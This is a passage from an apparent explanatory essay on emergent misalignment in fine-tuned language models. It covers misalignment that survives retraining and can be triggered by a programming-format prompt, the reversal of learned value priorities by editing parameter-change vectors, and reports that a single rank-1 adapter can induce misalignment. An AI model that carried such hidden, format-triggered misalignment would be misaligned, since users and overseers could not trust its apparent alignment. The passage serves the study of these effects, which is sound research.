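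Dubiński and colleagues found that retraining a misaligned model can leave some misalignment behind. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code seemed aligned on the standard questions after further training on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. Asking for answers in a programming format raised its misalignment rate tenfold, but only to 0.41%, so the retraining had also removed most of the misalignment triggered by that format.

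### Reversing one value priority

Experiments on moral dilemmas are closer to the brother's case. In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) created 12,000 dilemmas that set honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, or autonomy against honesty. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. Language models wrote and checked most of the data, and people wrote a separate test set of 60 dilemmas.

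For each pair of values, the researchers trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters to prioritise one value over the other. The models chose the intended option in more than 98% of the machine-written test dilemmas. After fine-tuning on example answers, they also chose it in more than 90% of the human-written ones.

The researchers then tried to reverse a learned priority without retraining the model on the opposite answers. They subtracted the original model's parameters from the trained model's to get a vector of changes. Reversing the whole vector produced unusable output, because training had also taught the model to answer in the right format. They estimated this formatting component by averaging the changes in two models trained on opposite sides of another dilemma, since the models' value preferences should roughly cancel. They kept the formatting component and reversed only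 the rest of the vector.

In most cases, the edited 3-billion-parameter models were at least 97% as accurate as models trained directly on the opposite priority. The main exception was honesty against justice in Hindi.

These changes seem to have been narrow. When the researchers combined the vector for putting honesty above justice with the vector for putting justice above autonomy, the resulting models chose almost at random between honesty and autonomy, though the two priorities together might suggest that they would choose honesty. The vectors for different priorities were more than 80 degrees apart, and at 90 degrees they would have no direction in common.

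However, unrelated vectors with millions of entries are usually close to 90 degrees apart, and a large angle between two sets of parameter changes does not guarantee that they affect different behaviour. Agarwal and Choudhury tested the models only on choices between two options involving these three values. They did not report whether a model trained to put honesty first also changed its views on other topics, such as punishment or charity. They warn that larger models might behave differently, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments only large models showed consistent spread.

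Unlike in emergent misalignment, both options in each dilemma are defensible. Putting honesty before autonomy is weak evidence about whether an author is generally malicious, so the inference account would predict less spread. If that is right, reversing a chatbot's advice about the brother might leave most of its other moral advice unchanged. It might still affect related questions, such as whether to report a friend, because someone who would report his own brother would probably report a friend too.

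### How small a narrow dataset is

A narrow dataset of six thousand examples is a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining data, and Jose and Stastny used only 24 training steps. The change to the model can be small too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that training a single rank-1 adapter, which can alter a block of parameters in only one direction, is enough to cause misalignment.

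But the signal in these datasets is strong, because nearly every example favours the same kind of response. If 6,000 raters split 52% to 48% in favour of reporting the brother, reporting leads by 240 votes. If all 6,000 favour reporting, the lead is 6,000, or 25 times as large. The fitted reward gap differs even more, since it has no upper limit when raters are unanimous. A dataset that covers few topics can therefore still contain a very large change in preferences.

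The experiments with mixed data are closer to a modest change, but even when insecure code makes up 5% of the data, those examples all encourage the same bad behaviour. None of these studies flipped a slim majority on a value-laden question and then checked the model's answers on unrelated ethical topics.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold used to score the same answers substantially shifts the misalignment rate. It also notes that a single rate doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that gives worse advice about everything, including whether to report a brother, may have become less competent without changing its values.
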